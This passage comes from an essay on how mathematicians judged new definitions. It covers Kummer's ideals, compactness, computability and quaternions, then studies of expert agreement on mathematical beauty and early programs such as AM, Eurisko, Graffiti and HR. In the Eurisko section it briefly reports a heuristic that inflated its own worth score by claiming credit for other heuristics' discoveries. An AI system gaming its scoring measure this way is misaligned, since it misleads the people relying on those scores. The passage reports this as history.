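Lemmermeyer, in *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers*, traces these substitutions to Carl Jacobi's lectures of 1836–37 and argues that Kummer's main aim was to extend the reciprocity laws. But evidence that ideal numbers were worth having soon came from a different problem. In April 1847, about two years after working out the basic theory, Kummer wrote to his former student Leopold Kronecker that three days earlier he had found a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for a certain class of exponents.

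It was less clear what an ideal number was. Richard Dedekind answered this in 1871. He replaced each ideal number with the set of all numbers in the system that it divides (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Ideal number*). P becomes the set of all a + b√−5 with a + b even. Dedekind called such a set an *ideal*. The sum of two members is also a member, and so is the product of a member and any number in the system. The product of two ideals is the set of all sums of products of their members. P·P contains 4, 2 + 2√−5 and (1 + √−5)² = −4 + 2√−5. Subtracting the first and third from the second gives 2, so 2 is also in P·P. Everything in P·P is a multiple of 2, so P·P is exactly the set of multiples of 2, as it should be.

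Kronecker preferred to avoid infinite sets and to answer every question by a finite calculation. In his approach, the expression 2 + (1 + √−5)x can stand for P, where x is only a placeholder. To test whether P divides a number, we multiply the number by 2 + (1 − √−5)x and check whether 2 divides every coefficient. For 1 + √−5, the result is 2(1 + √−5) + 6x. Both coefficients are divisible by 2, so P divides 1 + √−5. For 1, the result is 2 + (1 − √−5)x. Since 2 does not divide 1 − √−5, P does not divide 1.

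Both approaches restore unique factorisation, so mathematicians could not use that theorem to choose between them. Kronecker's gives explicit calculations, while Dedekind's gives a concept that makes sense in systems where nobody has a convenient formula. David Hilbert adopted ideals in an influential survey of number theory in 1897, and in the 1920s Emmy Noether and her students made them central to modern algebra. *Steht es alles wirklich schon bei Dedekind* stresses that several decades of intense research separate Dedekind's work from Noether's.

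People can still dispute whether the better approach won. In *Kronecker's Place in History*, Edwards argues that the dominance of one philosophical viewpoint has distorted how people see Kronecker. A review titled *David Hilbert* quotes Edwards's astonishment at a proof in Hilbert's survey. The proof begins by imagining all the integers of a number system in a list, then picks an entry with the smallest value of a certain kind. This shows that the entry exists but gives no way to find it. Choosing between Dedekind and Kronecker partly meant choosing which kinds of proof to accept, and no further theorem could have settled that.

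Mathematicians also had to settle what to count as a whole number in a larger system. Tappenden notes that Gauss and Kummer made the obvious choice, which happened to work in their cases but fails in general. It fails for the numbers a + b√−3 with a and b whole, where 4 = 2 · 2 = (1 + √−3)(1 − √−3) and even ideals do not restore unique factorisation. Dedekind's definition counts any number r + s√−3, with r and s fractions, that solves an equation with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. This admits (1 + √−3)/2, which solves x² − x + 1 = 0 and divides 1, so the two factorisations of 4 differ only as 2 · 2 differs from (−2) · (−2). With this definition, ideals factor uniquely in every system of the kind that Dedekind studied. A judge in 1871 could therefore have seen at once why it was better than the obvious choice.

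### Compactness: definitions that agree until the spaces get larger

Karl Weierstrass proved that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval reaches a maximum. In 1904 Maurice Fréchet set out to extend this theorem to more abstract spaces, including spaces whose points are themselves functions. For this he needed to say which property of an interval makes the theorem work, and he called it compactness. There were two main ways to define it:

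- *Sequential compactness:* every infinite sequence of points in the space has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space.
- *Open-cover compactness:* whenever a collection of open sets covers the space, finitely many of them already cover it. (An open set is one that includes a little room around each of its points.)

The numbers from 0 to 1, excluding 0, fail both tests. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on converges to 0, which is not in the set. The open intervals from 1/n to 2, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, cover the whole set, but any finite number of them leave out some numbers near 0.

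The limit-point and open-cover definitions are equivalent in every space that has a suitable notion of distance. Raman-Sundström (2010), in *A pedagogical history of compactness*, recounts that Fréchet himself preferred a more intuitive definition in terms of nested sets, and added one in terms of limit points because it was more useful. Felix Hausdorff also used limit points in 1914, and that version remained standard through the 1920s. Meanwhile, Pavel Alexandroff and Pavel Urysohn stated the open-cover definition for spaces in general. In 1906, a mathematician would have had little basis for choosing between the definitions, since they agreed wherever Fréchet could use them.

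They are not equivalent for very large products. A square is the product of two intervals, since each of its points is a pair of numbers, one from each interval. Now form the product of many intervals, with one copy of the interval from 0 to 1 for every number x between 0 and 1. A point of this product is a function that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each x, and a sequence of such functions converges if its values approach a limit at each x.

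Let fₙ(x) be the nth binary digit of x. This sequence has no convergent subsequence. Given any subsequence, such as f₂, f₅, f₉ and so on, choose a number x whose digits in those positions alternate between 0 and 1. The subsequence then alternates between 0 and 1 at x, so it does not converge. The product of the intervals is therefore not sequentially compact, although each interval is.

In the 1930s Andrey Tychonoff proved that any product of open-cover compact spaces, even an infinite one, is open-cover compact. This theorem is useful well outside topology. For example, it implies that if every finite set of points in the plane can be coloured with k colours so that points exactly one unit apart always differ, then so can the whole plane. A colouring of the plane is a point in a product with one factor for each point of the plane, where each factor is the list of k colours. Each condition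 on the colouring requires two points one unit apart to have different colours. The product is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, so if any finite number of these conditions can hold together, then all of them can.

Fréchet had started from Weierstrass's theorem, but it holds under both definitions, so it could not decide between them. The theorem that did came about thirty years after his first paper and concerned spaces he had not been able to handle. Late in life, Fréchet himself could only guess why he had chosen the word "compact".

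The sequential definition is still useful under its own name, and mathematicians also found a way to repair it. Sequences, whose terms follow the order of the whole numbers, are too short for the largest spaces. Raman-Sundström describes how E. H. Moore and H. L. Smith replaced them with *nets*, which allow much larger orderings. A space is open-cover compact exactly when every net in it has a convergent subnet, so the idea behind the sequential definition was sound.

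### Computability: equivalent definitions, unequal arguments

In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any formula of basic logic, whether it is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, they first had to define "mechanical procedure".

Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on his *lambda calculus*, a notation in which everything is a function. The number 3, for example, is the operation of applying a given function three times. Adding 2 to 3 means applying the function three times and then twice more. A calculation on whole numbers is *lambda-definable* if this notation can express it. It was not obvious that every calculation was lambda-definable, since Church's student Stephen Kleene needed ingenuity even to express subtracting 1.

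In about 1934, Church suggested that lambda-definability captured everything one could calculate by a fixed procedure. He reported in a letter that Kurt Gödel found the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church offered to show that his definition covered any alternative Gödel might propose. Gödel soon presented one, based on systems of equations, and Church and Kleene proved that the two definitions covered the same functions. This did not persuade Gödel, who was not sure that his own definition covered everything either.

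In 1936 Alan Turing, working separately in Cambridge, began by analysing how a person calculates on paper. The person can tell only finitely many symbols apart at a glance, can see only a limited part of the page at once, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Each step changes one symbol, moves attention a short distance or changes the state of mind. Turing then described a simple kind of machine that can take the same steps by reading and writing symbols on a tape, and argued that such machines can carry out any calculation the person can. He also proved that his machines compute exactly the lambda-definable functions.

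Church and Turing each used their own definition to prove that the decision procedure does not exist, and Church published first. The two definitions agree on which functions are computable, so any result about that carries over from one to the other. But it was Turing's analysis that convinced Gödel, and Church acknowledged that it made the link with the everyday idea of calculation more evident.

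Gödel accepted Church's theorems but doubted that the formal definition was faithful. He wanted a reason to believe that it matched what people meant by calculation. Agreement between definitions is some evidence of a match, but several people can leave out the same thing. Turing supplied an argument for the match, and mathematicians largely settled the question within about three years, much faster than the other questions.

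The definitions proved fruitful in different ways. One can count the steps a Turing machine takes and the tape it uses, which made these machines a natural basis for studying how much time and memory a problem needs. The lambda calculus became a foundation for programming languages and for proof assistants, including Lean. A judge in 1937 who discarded one definition because it was equivalent to the other would have lost a great deal.

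### Quaternions: a verdict that changed with the work

Multiplying by a complex number can rotate a plane. William Rowan Hamilton spent years looking for numbers that would do the same for three-dimensional space, and in 1843 found that he needed four components. A *quaternion* has the form a + bi + cj + dk, where i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. The order of multiplication matters, since ij = k but ji = −k.

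Hamilton thought that quaternions were as important for his century as calculus had been for the seventeenth, and he worked on them until he died in 1865. There were unusually good mathematical reasons to consider the definition natural. One can divide by any quaternion except 0, and multiplication is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). In 1878 Georg Frobenius proved that the real numbers, the complex numbers and the quaternions are the only finite-dimensional systems over the real numbers with both properties.

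Physicists mostly wanted something else. If v and w are quaternions with no ordinary number part, their product combines two quantities:

vw = −(v · w) + v × w

The dot product v · w is a number, useful for calculating quantities such as the work done by a force. The cross product v × w is a vector at right angles to v and w, useful for calculating turning effects. In the 1880s Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside independently decided to use these two products separately. This removed the awkward minus sign that had made the square of any velocity negative. It also gave up division, and the result of repeated cross products depends on how they are grouped: i × (i × j) is −j, but (i × i) × j is 0. After a bad-tempered public argument in the 1890s, physicists and engineers adopted vectors and taught them to their students.

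Quaternions came back when people began to compute large numbers of rotations. To rotate by an angle θ about an axis u of length 1, form q = cos(θ/2) + u sin(θ/2) and replace each vector v by qvq⁻¹. To combine two rotations, multiply their quaternions. A quarter-turn about the vertical axis followed by a quarter-turn about the first horizontal axis gives

(1 + i)/√2 · (1 + k)/√2 = (1 + i − j + k)/2.

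The ordinary number part is 1/2, the cosine of 60°, so the result is a single turn of 120° about the direction i − j + k. This is hard to see from the two quarter-turns.

The usual alternative to a quaternion is a matrix, here a three-by-three table of numbers. A quaternion uses four numbers instead of nine, and multiplying two takes 16 ordinary multiplications instead of 27. Quaternions also make it easier to correct rounding errors and simple to move smoothly from one orientation to another. Ken Shoemake brought this last technique to computer animation in 1985, and quaternions are now common in graphics, robotics and spacecraft control.

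Hamilton's contemporaries already knew the quaternion formula for rotations, but they had no reason to apply it thousands of times a second. It was reasonable for Gibbs and Heaviside to prefer vectors for electromagnetism, just as it is reasonable for animators to use quaternions now.

### What a judge could have known

The quickest evidence in these episodes came from existing problems, and using it didn't require predicting what mathematicians would be doing in fifty years. Kummer's theory soon gave a partial proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Dedekind's choice of which numbers to count as whole numbers kept unique factorisation for ideals, which the obvious choice lost.

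Agreement between independent definitions also appeared early, but it is harder to interpret. It suggests that people have found more than an accident of notation, but not which version to build on. The agreement may also depend on looking at too few cases, as it did for compactness. Tappenden observes that definitions which are equivalent in their original setting can stop being equivalent in a larger one, and that the larger setting can show which one the results depended on. A judge can therefore test rival definitions in a more general setting and check which theorems still hold under each.

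AI systems might shorten some of these delays. Compactness took thirty years to settle, and much of that time passed before anyone proved the theorem that separated the definitions. A system that proves theorems quickly could explore many larger settings in a day, but someone would still have to recognise that products of spaces were an important one. Faster proofs would have done little for quaternions, whose revival depended on computers, or for the choice between Dedekind's and Kronecker's approaches, which depended on what mathematicians wanted from a proof.

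### The missing failures

A serious limitation of these five cases is that they don't show how often a promising definition fails. People write histories of definitions that became important, such as compactness, and not of one that appeared in a single paper in 1906 and was never used again.

The size of this gap matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10 definitions in every 1,000 are fruitful, and that an early check, such as whether the definition simplifies an existing proof, passes 9 of the 10. If it also passes 300 of the other 990, only about 3 percent of the definitions that pass are fruitful. If it passes just 30 of the others, about 23 percent are. Successful cases can indicate how many fruitful definitions a check would have passed, but not how many unfruitful ones, and an AI system that writes definitions by the thousand could produce a great many of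 those.

A few definitions seemed to fail, and some of them later recovered. In 1907 Frigyes Riesz proposed axioms for topology based on limit points, and Raman-Sundström says this work did not lead to a fruitful line of research. An observer in 1920 could reasonably have dismissed it. But it contained essentially the idea of an *ultrafilter*, which returned in 1937 when Henri Cartan introduced filters as another way to overcome the limitations of sequences.

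A better way to study the problem is to look at a concept before it is clear whether mathematicians will keep it. Corfield tried this with *groupoids* in an earlier book chapter, *The importance of mathematical conceptualisation*. A group is a collection of reversible operations, any two of which can be combined. In a groupoid, two operations can be combined only if the second starts where the first ends. The mathematician Ronald Brown compares this to travel, where round trips from the Welsh town of Bangor form a group and trips between all the cities of the United Kingdom form a groupoid.

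Heinrich Brandt defined groupoids in 1926. In 1985 Alexander Grothendieck, one of the century's leading mathematicians, called their systematic use a significant conceptual advance. Yet in 1996 the geometer Alan Weinstein was still trying to persuade colleagues that groups do not capture every kind of symmetry. Corfield's explanation is that groupoids helped reorganise old subjects and suggest new ones, but for a long time gave people few new ways to solve existing problems. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the quickest kind of evidence, which is whether a definition helps solve existing problems. Using that test alone, mathematicians would have rejected groupoids for decades.

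Even groupoids had famous supporters, so they are hardly a typical definition. History can also mislead us about the losing approaches that are still remembered. *Algebraic Geometry Between Noether and Noether* counts Kronecker among the major figures in creating higher-dimensional algebraic geometry, and remarks that mathematicians long "had their way with the history" of the subject. After Hilbert's survey, far more people worked with ideals than with Kronecker's methods, so what each approach later achieved partly reflects how many people worked on it. To find out how often definitions fail, someone would have to choose a sample without knowing the outcomes and follow every definition in it. The sample could be all the new definitions in one year's issues of a journal.

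## Do mathematicians agree on what is good or interesting?

Mathematicians often needed years or decades to choose between definitions. A supervisor who has to judge AI-made work this month will probably ask an expert instead, which is safe only if another expert would have given much the same answer. *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* (Löwe, 2022) takes it as undisputed that mathematicians often disagree about whether a result is interesting. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to measure such disagreement, but mostly by asking about the beauty or quality of existing proofs and equations rather than the promise of new definitions or conjectures.

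### The words mathematicians use for proofs

Tao's list of 21 kinds of good mathematics raises the question of whether so many qualities are really separate. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, used the list as a starting point for a set of 80 adjectives. They asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and to rate how accurately each adjective described it. They then looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together, and found four:

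- *Aesthetics:* striking, ingenious, profound, beautiful
- *Intricacy:* dense, difficult, intricate, and the opposite of simple
- *Utility:* practical, informative, applicable, useful
- *Precision:* careful, precise, meticulous, rigorous

The four are largely independent, so knowing that a mathematician finds a proof careful tells us little about whether they find it beautiful.

The ratings for "beautiful" and "simple" had a correlation of only 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, even though many mathematicians have said that beautiful proofs are simple ones. "Beautiful" correlated much more strongly with "enlightening", at 0.57.

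"Fruitful" was also among the 80 adjectives. It was associated about equally with aesthetics and utility, and its correlation with "beautiful" was 0.35. Mathematicians who called a proof beautiful were somewhat more likely to call it fruitful, but the link is too weak for beauty to be a good proxy. These ratings are only impressions, since nobody checked what the proofs had led to.

The study describes how mathematicians use these words, but because each participant chose their own proof, it doesn't show whether two of them would describe the same proof in the same way.

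### One proof, 112 mathematicians

In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) gave 112 mathematicians the same short proof. The theorem says that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. To prove it, consider every line through at least two of the points, and choose one of these lines and a given point P not on it that are as close together as possible. Let Q be the place on the line nearest to P. If the line contained three of the given points, two of them, A and B, would lie on the same side of Q, with A nearer to Q (or at Q itself). But A would then be closer to the line through P and B than P is to the original line, which contradicts the choice.

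The proof comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection inspired by Paul Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. Its editors call this proof "simply the best". The participants, who did not know its source, rated it on four adjectives for each dimension, giving each dimension a score from 4 to 20. On aesthetics, 60 percent scored it below the midpoint of 12 and 32 percent scored it above.

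The mathematicians also disagreed about which qualities the proof had. One group of 51 rated it high on aesthetics, precision and utility. Another 25 thought it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the remaining 36 gave it low scores on everything. Neither their career stage nor whether they worked in pure or applied mathematics predicted their ratings.

This is only one proof, and the aesthetics score was based on the words "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking". A mathematician could reasonably find a ten-line argument beautiful but not profound. Still, a supervisor who asked only one of these people could have got almost any answer.

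Mathematicians rarely openly disagree this much when someone publicly praises a piece of mathematics, perhaps partly because people adjust their opinions to those of others. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, tested this by showing the same proof to another 203 mathematicians and telling half of them which book it came from. Among pure mathematicians, those told the source gave the proof an average aesthetics score of 12.7, and the others gave it 10.6. Applied mathematicians and statisticians gave it about the same score either way, probably because fewer of them know Erdős's joke. The source made no clear difference to the scores for intricacy, precision or utility.

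A short note about where a proof came from moved the average from below the midpoint to above it. Anyone asking experts about AI-made work should therefore collect their opinions separately and before telling them who else admires it.

### Comparing instead of rating

A low score can mean that a mathematician dislikes a proof or that they mark strictly. Suppose one mathematician gives three proofs 18, 15 and 13, and another gives them 11, 8 and 5. They rank the proofs in the same order, but anyone who compared their scores on only one proof would conclude that they disagree.

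Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, avoided this problem by showing people two equations at a time and asking which was more beautiful. They recruited 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates. Each person made 20 choices, which the researchers used to calculate a beauty score for each of 20 equations. To check the scores, they repeatedly drew two panels of 12 people from the same group and compared their results. The average correlation was between 0.70 and 0.72 in each of the three groups.

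The groups also agreed with each other. The British mathematicians' scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' scores and 0.78 with the undergraduates'. All three groups put Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first. In a second experiment, 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs, five of them from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, and the correlation between panels was 0.64.

These figures are about the averages of panels, and individuals agree much less. The scores come from a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers an equation with score a to one with score b is

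1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Among the British mathematicians, Pythagoras's theorem came fourth with a score of 0.76, and the triangle inequality (a general form of the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together) came tenth with −0.05. The formula gives a 69 percent chance that a mathematician prefers Pythagoras's theorem to the triangle inequality. Two mathematicians picked at random would therefore make the same choice about 57 percent of the time (0.69² + 0.31²), compared with 50 percent if they each tossed a coin. Between Euler's identity and the equation in last place, 98 percent would prefer Euler's identity, so two mathematicians would nearly always agree.

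This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Mathematicians mostly agree about extreme cases and often disagree about the rest, and averaging a dozen opinions reveals a shared ranking that one or two would not. A supervisor could use a panel of that size to identify the best and worst of a batch of AI-made definitions, but would have no good reason to trust a single expert's choice between two decent ones.

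Sa and colleagues also found that British participants tended to prefer shorter equations. The Chinese mathematicians showed a similar trend, but it was statistically uncertain. This is mostly compatible with the finding that beauty is not simplicity, because a short equation need not be simple. Euler's identity is very short, but understanding why it is true takes a good deal of mathematics.

### Agreeing on the reasons

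Two experts can rank ideas the same way for different reasons. Suppose that both prefer definition A to definition B, one because A shortens existing proofs and the other because A is more general. An AI system then offers definition C, which is more general than A but makes the proofs longer. The first expert will prefer A and the second will prefer C, although nobody could have predicted this disagreement from their earlier choices. If experts agree on a ranking but not on the reasons for it, a supervisor can't safely extend that ranking to a new kind of idea.

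Sa and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) came closer to doing so by asking 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of one proposition on a specific quality, how well they explained it. The mathematicians agreed very closely, even though some of their judgements conflicted with philosophers' claims about which kinds of proof explain. They evidently shared a sense of what explains a result, though they had no agreed theory of it.

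This is the most encouraging of the experiments for a supervisor, because explaining why something is true is closer to fruitfulness than beauty is. Tappenden's account of significant consequences rests on "why?" questions. But the mathematicians compared proofs of a single proposition, so they were judging answers to one question. It is much harder to judge whether a new concept will explain things nobody has asked about yet.

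People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, tested whether undergraduates find a proof beautiful when they understand it, which would explain the link between "beautiful" and "enlightening". Students' beauty ratings tended to rise with how well they said they understood a proof, but had almost no relation to their scores on two tests of understanding. If experts are similar, an expert who finds an AI-written theory illuminating may only be reporting a feeling of understanding, which fluent writing can produce.

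### Agreeing because of shared training

Two experts may agree because they noticed the same merit independently, or because they learned the same opinion from the same teachers and textbooks. One way to tell which is to ask people without mathematical training.

For *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty*, Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) recruited 300 Americans online and showed them four short mathematical arguments. One was Gauss's trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100, which pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on to make 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Participants rated how similar each argument was to each of four landscape paintings. If people had no shared sense of an argument's character, their ratings should have been random.

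Participants agreed weakly, but more than they would have by chance. At most 37 percent favoured the same painting as the match for any one argument, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The typical participant's ranking of the 16 pairs correlated at 0.22 with everyone else's average ranking. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the researchers repeated the experiment with piano music instead of paintings.

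The task measures whether people sense a resemblance, which is quite different from judging quality, and they can agree on a resemblance for superficial reasons. In a pilot study, some participants matched an argument with a painting of bears because the argument mentioned a group of friends, so the researchers removed that painting. In a further study, they asked people to rate artworks and arguments directly for beauty and other qualities, and found that elegance, profundity and clarity were the main components of beauty in both.

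Mathematical training may affect these judgments. The music experiment also included 28 Yale students taking mathematics courses. Their rankings correlated at 0.60 with those of online participants who had studied mathematics beyond calculus, but at only 0.13 with those of online participants who had not. The painting experiment's comparison between online participants and eight professional mathematicians was too small to support firm conclusions.

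The agreement between British and Chinese mathematicians could still come partly from shared training. Sa and colleagues point to real differences between the two countries' mathematical traditions and teaching, but students everywhere meet Pythagoras's theorem, and many hear that Euler's identity is beautiful. People also tend to like what they have seen often. Sa and colleagues did not measure how familiar the equations were, and they acknowledge that familiarity could explain some of the agreement.

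Agreement that comes from shared training can still be useful. Radiologists agree about X-rays largely because they trained in similar ways, and we trust them because later tests usually confirm their diagnoses. Trusting mathematical taste in the same way would require evidence that the ideas experts prefer early on later prove fruitful, and none of these experiments looked for it. Without such evidence, ten experts with the same training may be little better than one, especially at judging an unfamiliar concept. Groupoids had distinguished supporters for decades while most mathematicians were content with groups, so a panel chosen to represent the majority would probably have underrated them.

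Experts will probably disagree more about new definitions and conjectures than they did about these equations and proofs. Most of the equations were well known and their uses were already in textbooks, while someone judging a new definition has to guess how it will be used. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have run the same kind of comparison on unfamiliar definitions.

### Do referees agree about importance?

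There does not seem to be a sound study of how reliably referees agree on whether new mathematics is important. Journal records ought to contain better evidence on this than any laboratory study, because editors ask experts for that judgment every day.

The nearest thing is a 2010 study of conferences in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which Löwe carried out with two colleagues. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*,

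κ = (F − E) / (1 − E),

where F is how often two referees agree and E is how often they would agree by chance. If two referees each accept half of all papers, they will agree half the time by luck, so actual agreement of 75 percent gives a kappa of 0.5. The values for the conferences were considerably higher than those for journals in clinical neuroscience, where referees hardly agreed more than chance would predict, and in information science.

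But a referee's recommendation combines several judgements, including whether the paper is correct, new and surprising. Löwe later built a simple mathematical model to see what kappa can show about these judgements. Suppose that 20 percent of papers contain a fatal error and that referees accept half of the papers in which they find none. If the referees catch every error but otherwise decide independently, kappa is only 0.17. If they catch one error in ten but agree on 80 percent of the papers in which neither finds an error, kappa is 0.58.

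Löwe suggests that shared values might therefore explain the high agreement at the conferences, but says that establishing this would take a detailed study. Even if a study did establish it, the shared values could include a liking for certain subjects or difficult proofs as well as a sense of what is important.

Mathematics journals also usually send a paper to only one referee for a full report, so there is no second report to compare. However, some ask about importance separately. Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* draws on 95 interviews with editors and publishers to describe how top journals use "quick opinions". The editor asks senior experts whether a paper is important enough, and sends it for a full check of correctness only if their replies are favorable. Where an editor has asked two or more experts about the same paper, their replies would show how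 far they agreed about its importance before anyone had checked the proofs. If a journal opened its files, researchers could do the missing study, and could use the older papers to see whose opinions had held up.

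## What happened when programs were given rules for what is interesting?

Even a dozen experts would struggle to judge definitions that an AI system writes by the thousand. An alternative is to write rules for what makes an idea interesting and have a program apply them. Computer scientists have been trying this since the 1970s. Their programs have rediscovered some important concepts and produced a few conjectures that mathematicians thought worth proving. But under each of their rules, some worthless ideas also score highly.

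### AM and Eurisko

The first famous attempt was AM, a doctoral project that Douglas Lenat completed in 1976. It invented definitions and made conjectures but could not prove anything. Lenat (1979) describes how it worked in *AM article for AI Handbook*. AM started with 115 basic concepts, such as sets and equality. It stored each concept as a form with 25 slots for information such as definitions, examples, generalisations and a number for the concept's worth. It also had more than 200 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for what to try in a given situation. The heuristics proposed tasks, such as finding examples of primes, and attached reasons to them. AM used the reasons to rate each task, carried out the one with the highest rating, and repeated the process.

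Lenat and, later, Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explain how this led from lists to a famous conjecture about primes:

1. AM found very few examples of equal lists. One heuristic for rare concepts is to loosen the definition, which produced "has the same length as".
2. Another heuristic looked for a standard form in which lists of the same length become equal. AM replaced every item with the symbol T, so any list of three items became TTT. These strings behave like whole numbers.
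3. Restricting list operations to these strings gave addition and multiplication. Joining TT and TTT, for example, gives TTTTT.
4. Running multiplication backwards gave the divisors of a number. AM then singled out the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.
5. AM restricted addition to primes and found the even numbers among the sums. This became Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

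Within a couple of hours AM had defined about 300 concepts, and Lenat counted half of them as well known. Then it stalled. Lenat's first explanation was that AM could discover new concepts but not new heuristics for them. Haase found a more specific fault in step 2. That heuristic could recognise only a few simple changes to lists, and the strings of Ts gave it nothing further to work on, so it succeeded only once. Lenat, not AM, named the strings "Numbers".

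AM appeared to have good taste partly because of the order in which it did things. When Lenat made it alternate between its highest-rated task and a random one, its speed only halved, but the person using it no longer found it at all credible as a researcher.

One of AM's most productive heuristics defines a new concept for the overlap when some but not most examples of one concept are also examples of another. Haase credits this heuristic with the discovery of primes, but it would also create Lipton's special primes. The numbers 3, 5, 11, 17 and 29 each begin a pair of primes two apart. Adding 4 to each gives 7, 9, 15, 21 and 33, of which only 7 is prime. Because some but not most of the numbers give a prime, the heuristic would create a concept whose only example is 3.

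Lenat next built Eurisko to discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts. He reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that this was much harder than expected. AM had worked by making small changes to programs in Lisp, a language that suits mathematics so well that a small change to one useful concept often gives another. For example, a program can check whether two lists are equal by comparing their items one by one until the lists run out. Without the comparison, the same program checks whether the lists have the same length. But when Lenat applied such changes to heuristics, the results were almost always useless. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the way a program represents its ideas is crucial to what it can discover.

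Lenat therefore designed a language in which small changes to a heuristic usually made sense, and reported some successes in areas from number theory to the design of naval fleets for a game. Eurisko also showed how a score for worth can go wrong, when one new heuristic earned a very high score by listing itself as a discoverer of other heuristics' valuable finds.

Other researchers found it hard to learn from this work. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance", which gave others little to build on. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, counted three explanations that Lenat and his co-authors had successively given for AM's successes and failures, none of which anyone had rigorously tested. Dietterich suspected that AM's ways of building concepts produced so many interesting ones that almost any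 search would have found some. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already provided some evidence for this with a program that applied a set of operations by brute force and found addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms.

If Dietterich was right, AM's rules about interest contributed little. To test this, someone would have to run the same program with its scores switched off and see how much worse it did, because a list of famous rediscoveries can't show how much the rules helped.

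### Graffiti, HR and the Ramanujan Machine

In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a narrower program called Graffiti, which made conjectures about *graphs*, sets of points with lines joining some of them. Graffiti searched for inequalities that held for every graph in a stored collection. There are far too many such inequalities, so later versions kept a new one only if it gave a tighter bound than all the earlier ones on at least one stored graph.

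Suppose we want lower bounds on a graph's *independence number*, the largest number of points we can choose without including two that share a line. The collection has three graphs: four points with a line between every two, a star with a centre and four arms, and a ring of six points. The program tries three bounds in the order shown:

| | Four points, all joined | Star with four arms | Ring of six |
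|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Average distance between two points | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Radius (fewest steps in which some point can reach all the others) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Number of points ÷ (most lines at any point + 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The program keeps the average distance because it has no earlier bound to compare it with. It keeps the radius because the radius gives a stronger bound on the ring, 3 rather than 1.8. It discards the last bound because that bound is never stronger than both of the others.

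But the discarded bound is a standard result in graph theory, and it would have survived if the collection had included the Petersen graph. That graph has 10 points with three lines at each, so the bound gives 10/4 = 2.5, which is higher than both the radius (2) and the average distance (about 1.7).

The rule can also keep a trivial result. In a connected graph with at least three points, the independence number is at least the number of dead ends (points with only one line). This is obvious, because two dead ends that shared a line would be cut off from everything else. But the program would keep this bound because it gives 4 for the star, which is more than 1.6.

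Graffiti still had more influence on mathematicians than AM did. In 1988 Fan Chung proved its conjecture that the independence number is never less than the average distance. In the same year Paul Erdős, János Pach and Joel Spencer disproved its conjecture that the average distance is never more than the sum of 1/d over all the points, where d is the number of lines at a point. Graffiti's rule shortened the list of conjectures, but people still chose which ones were worth their time.

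Simon Colton's program HR, named after the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan, returned to inventing concepts. It used a small set of rules to build new concepts from old ones and several measures to decide which concepts to develop. It found the *refactorable* numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Colton published a paper about these numbers, but two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990.

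Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, give formulas for five of HR's measures. It is easy to find a worthless concept that does well on each:

| Measure | A concept scores well if | Worthless concept that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | few other concepts have the same examples | "n is 8,633" |
| Parsimony | it has few inputs | "n is not 7" |
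| Productivity | the program uses it to build many others | "special prime", after the program adds "special prime or 1", "special prime or 2" and so on |
| Applicability | a large share of known cases are examples | "n equals n" |
| Comprehensibility | it takes few steps to construct | "n is 0" |

Using several measures together helps less than one might hope. For example, "n is 8,633" does well on three of the five measures because it is novel, has one input and takes one step to construct from equality.

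The Ramanujan Machine, which a team led by Ido Kaminer described in 2021, searches for formulas for constants such as π and e. It calculates many digits of each candidate and keeps those that match the constant. One of its formulas is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − ...)))).

Matching many digits is strong evidence that a formula is true, but not that it is worth having. If we take 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − ...)) and double both the 1 and the whole bracket it is divided by, we get 3 − 2/(8 − 4/(5 − ...)). This has exactly the same value, and anyone can make endless "new" formulas this way.

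### Letting a program find the rule

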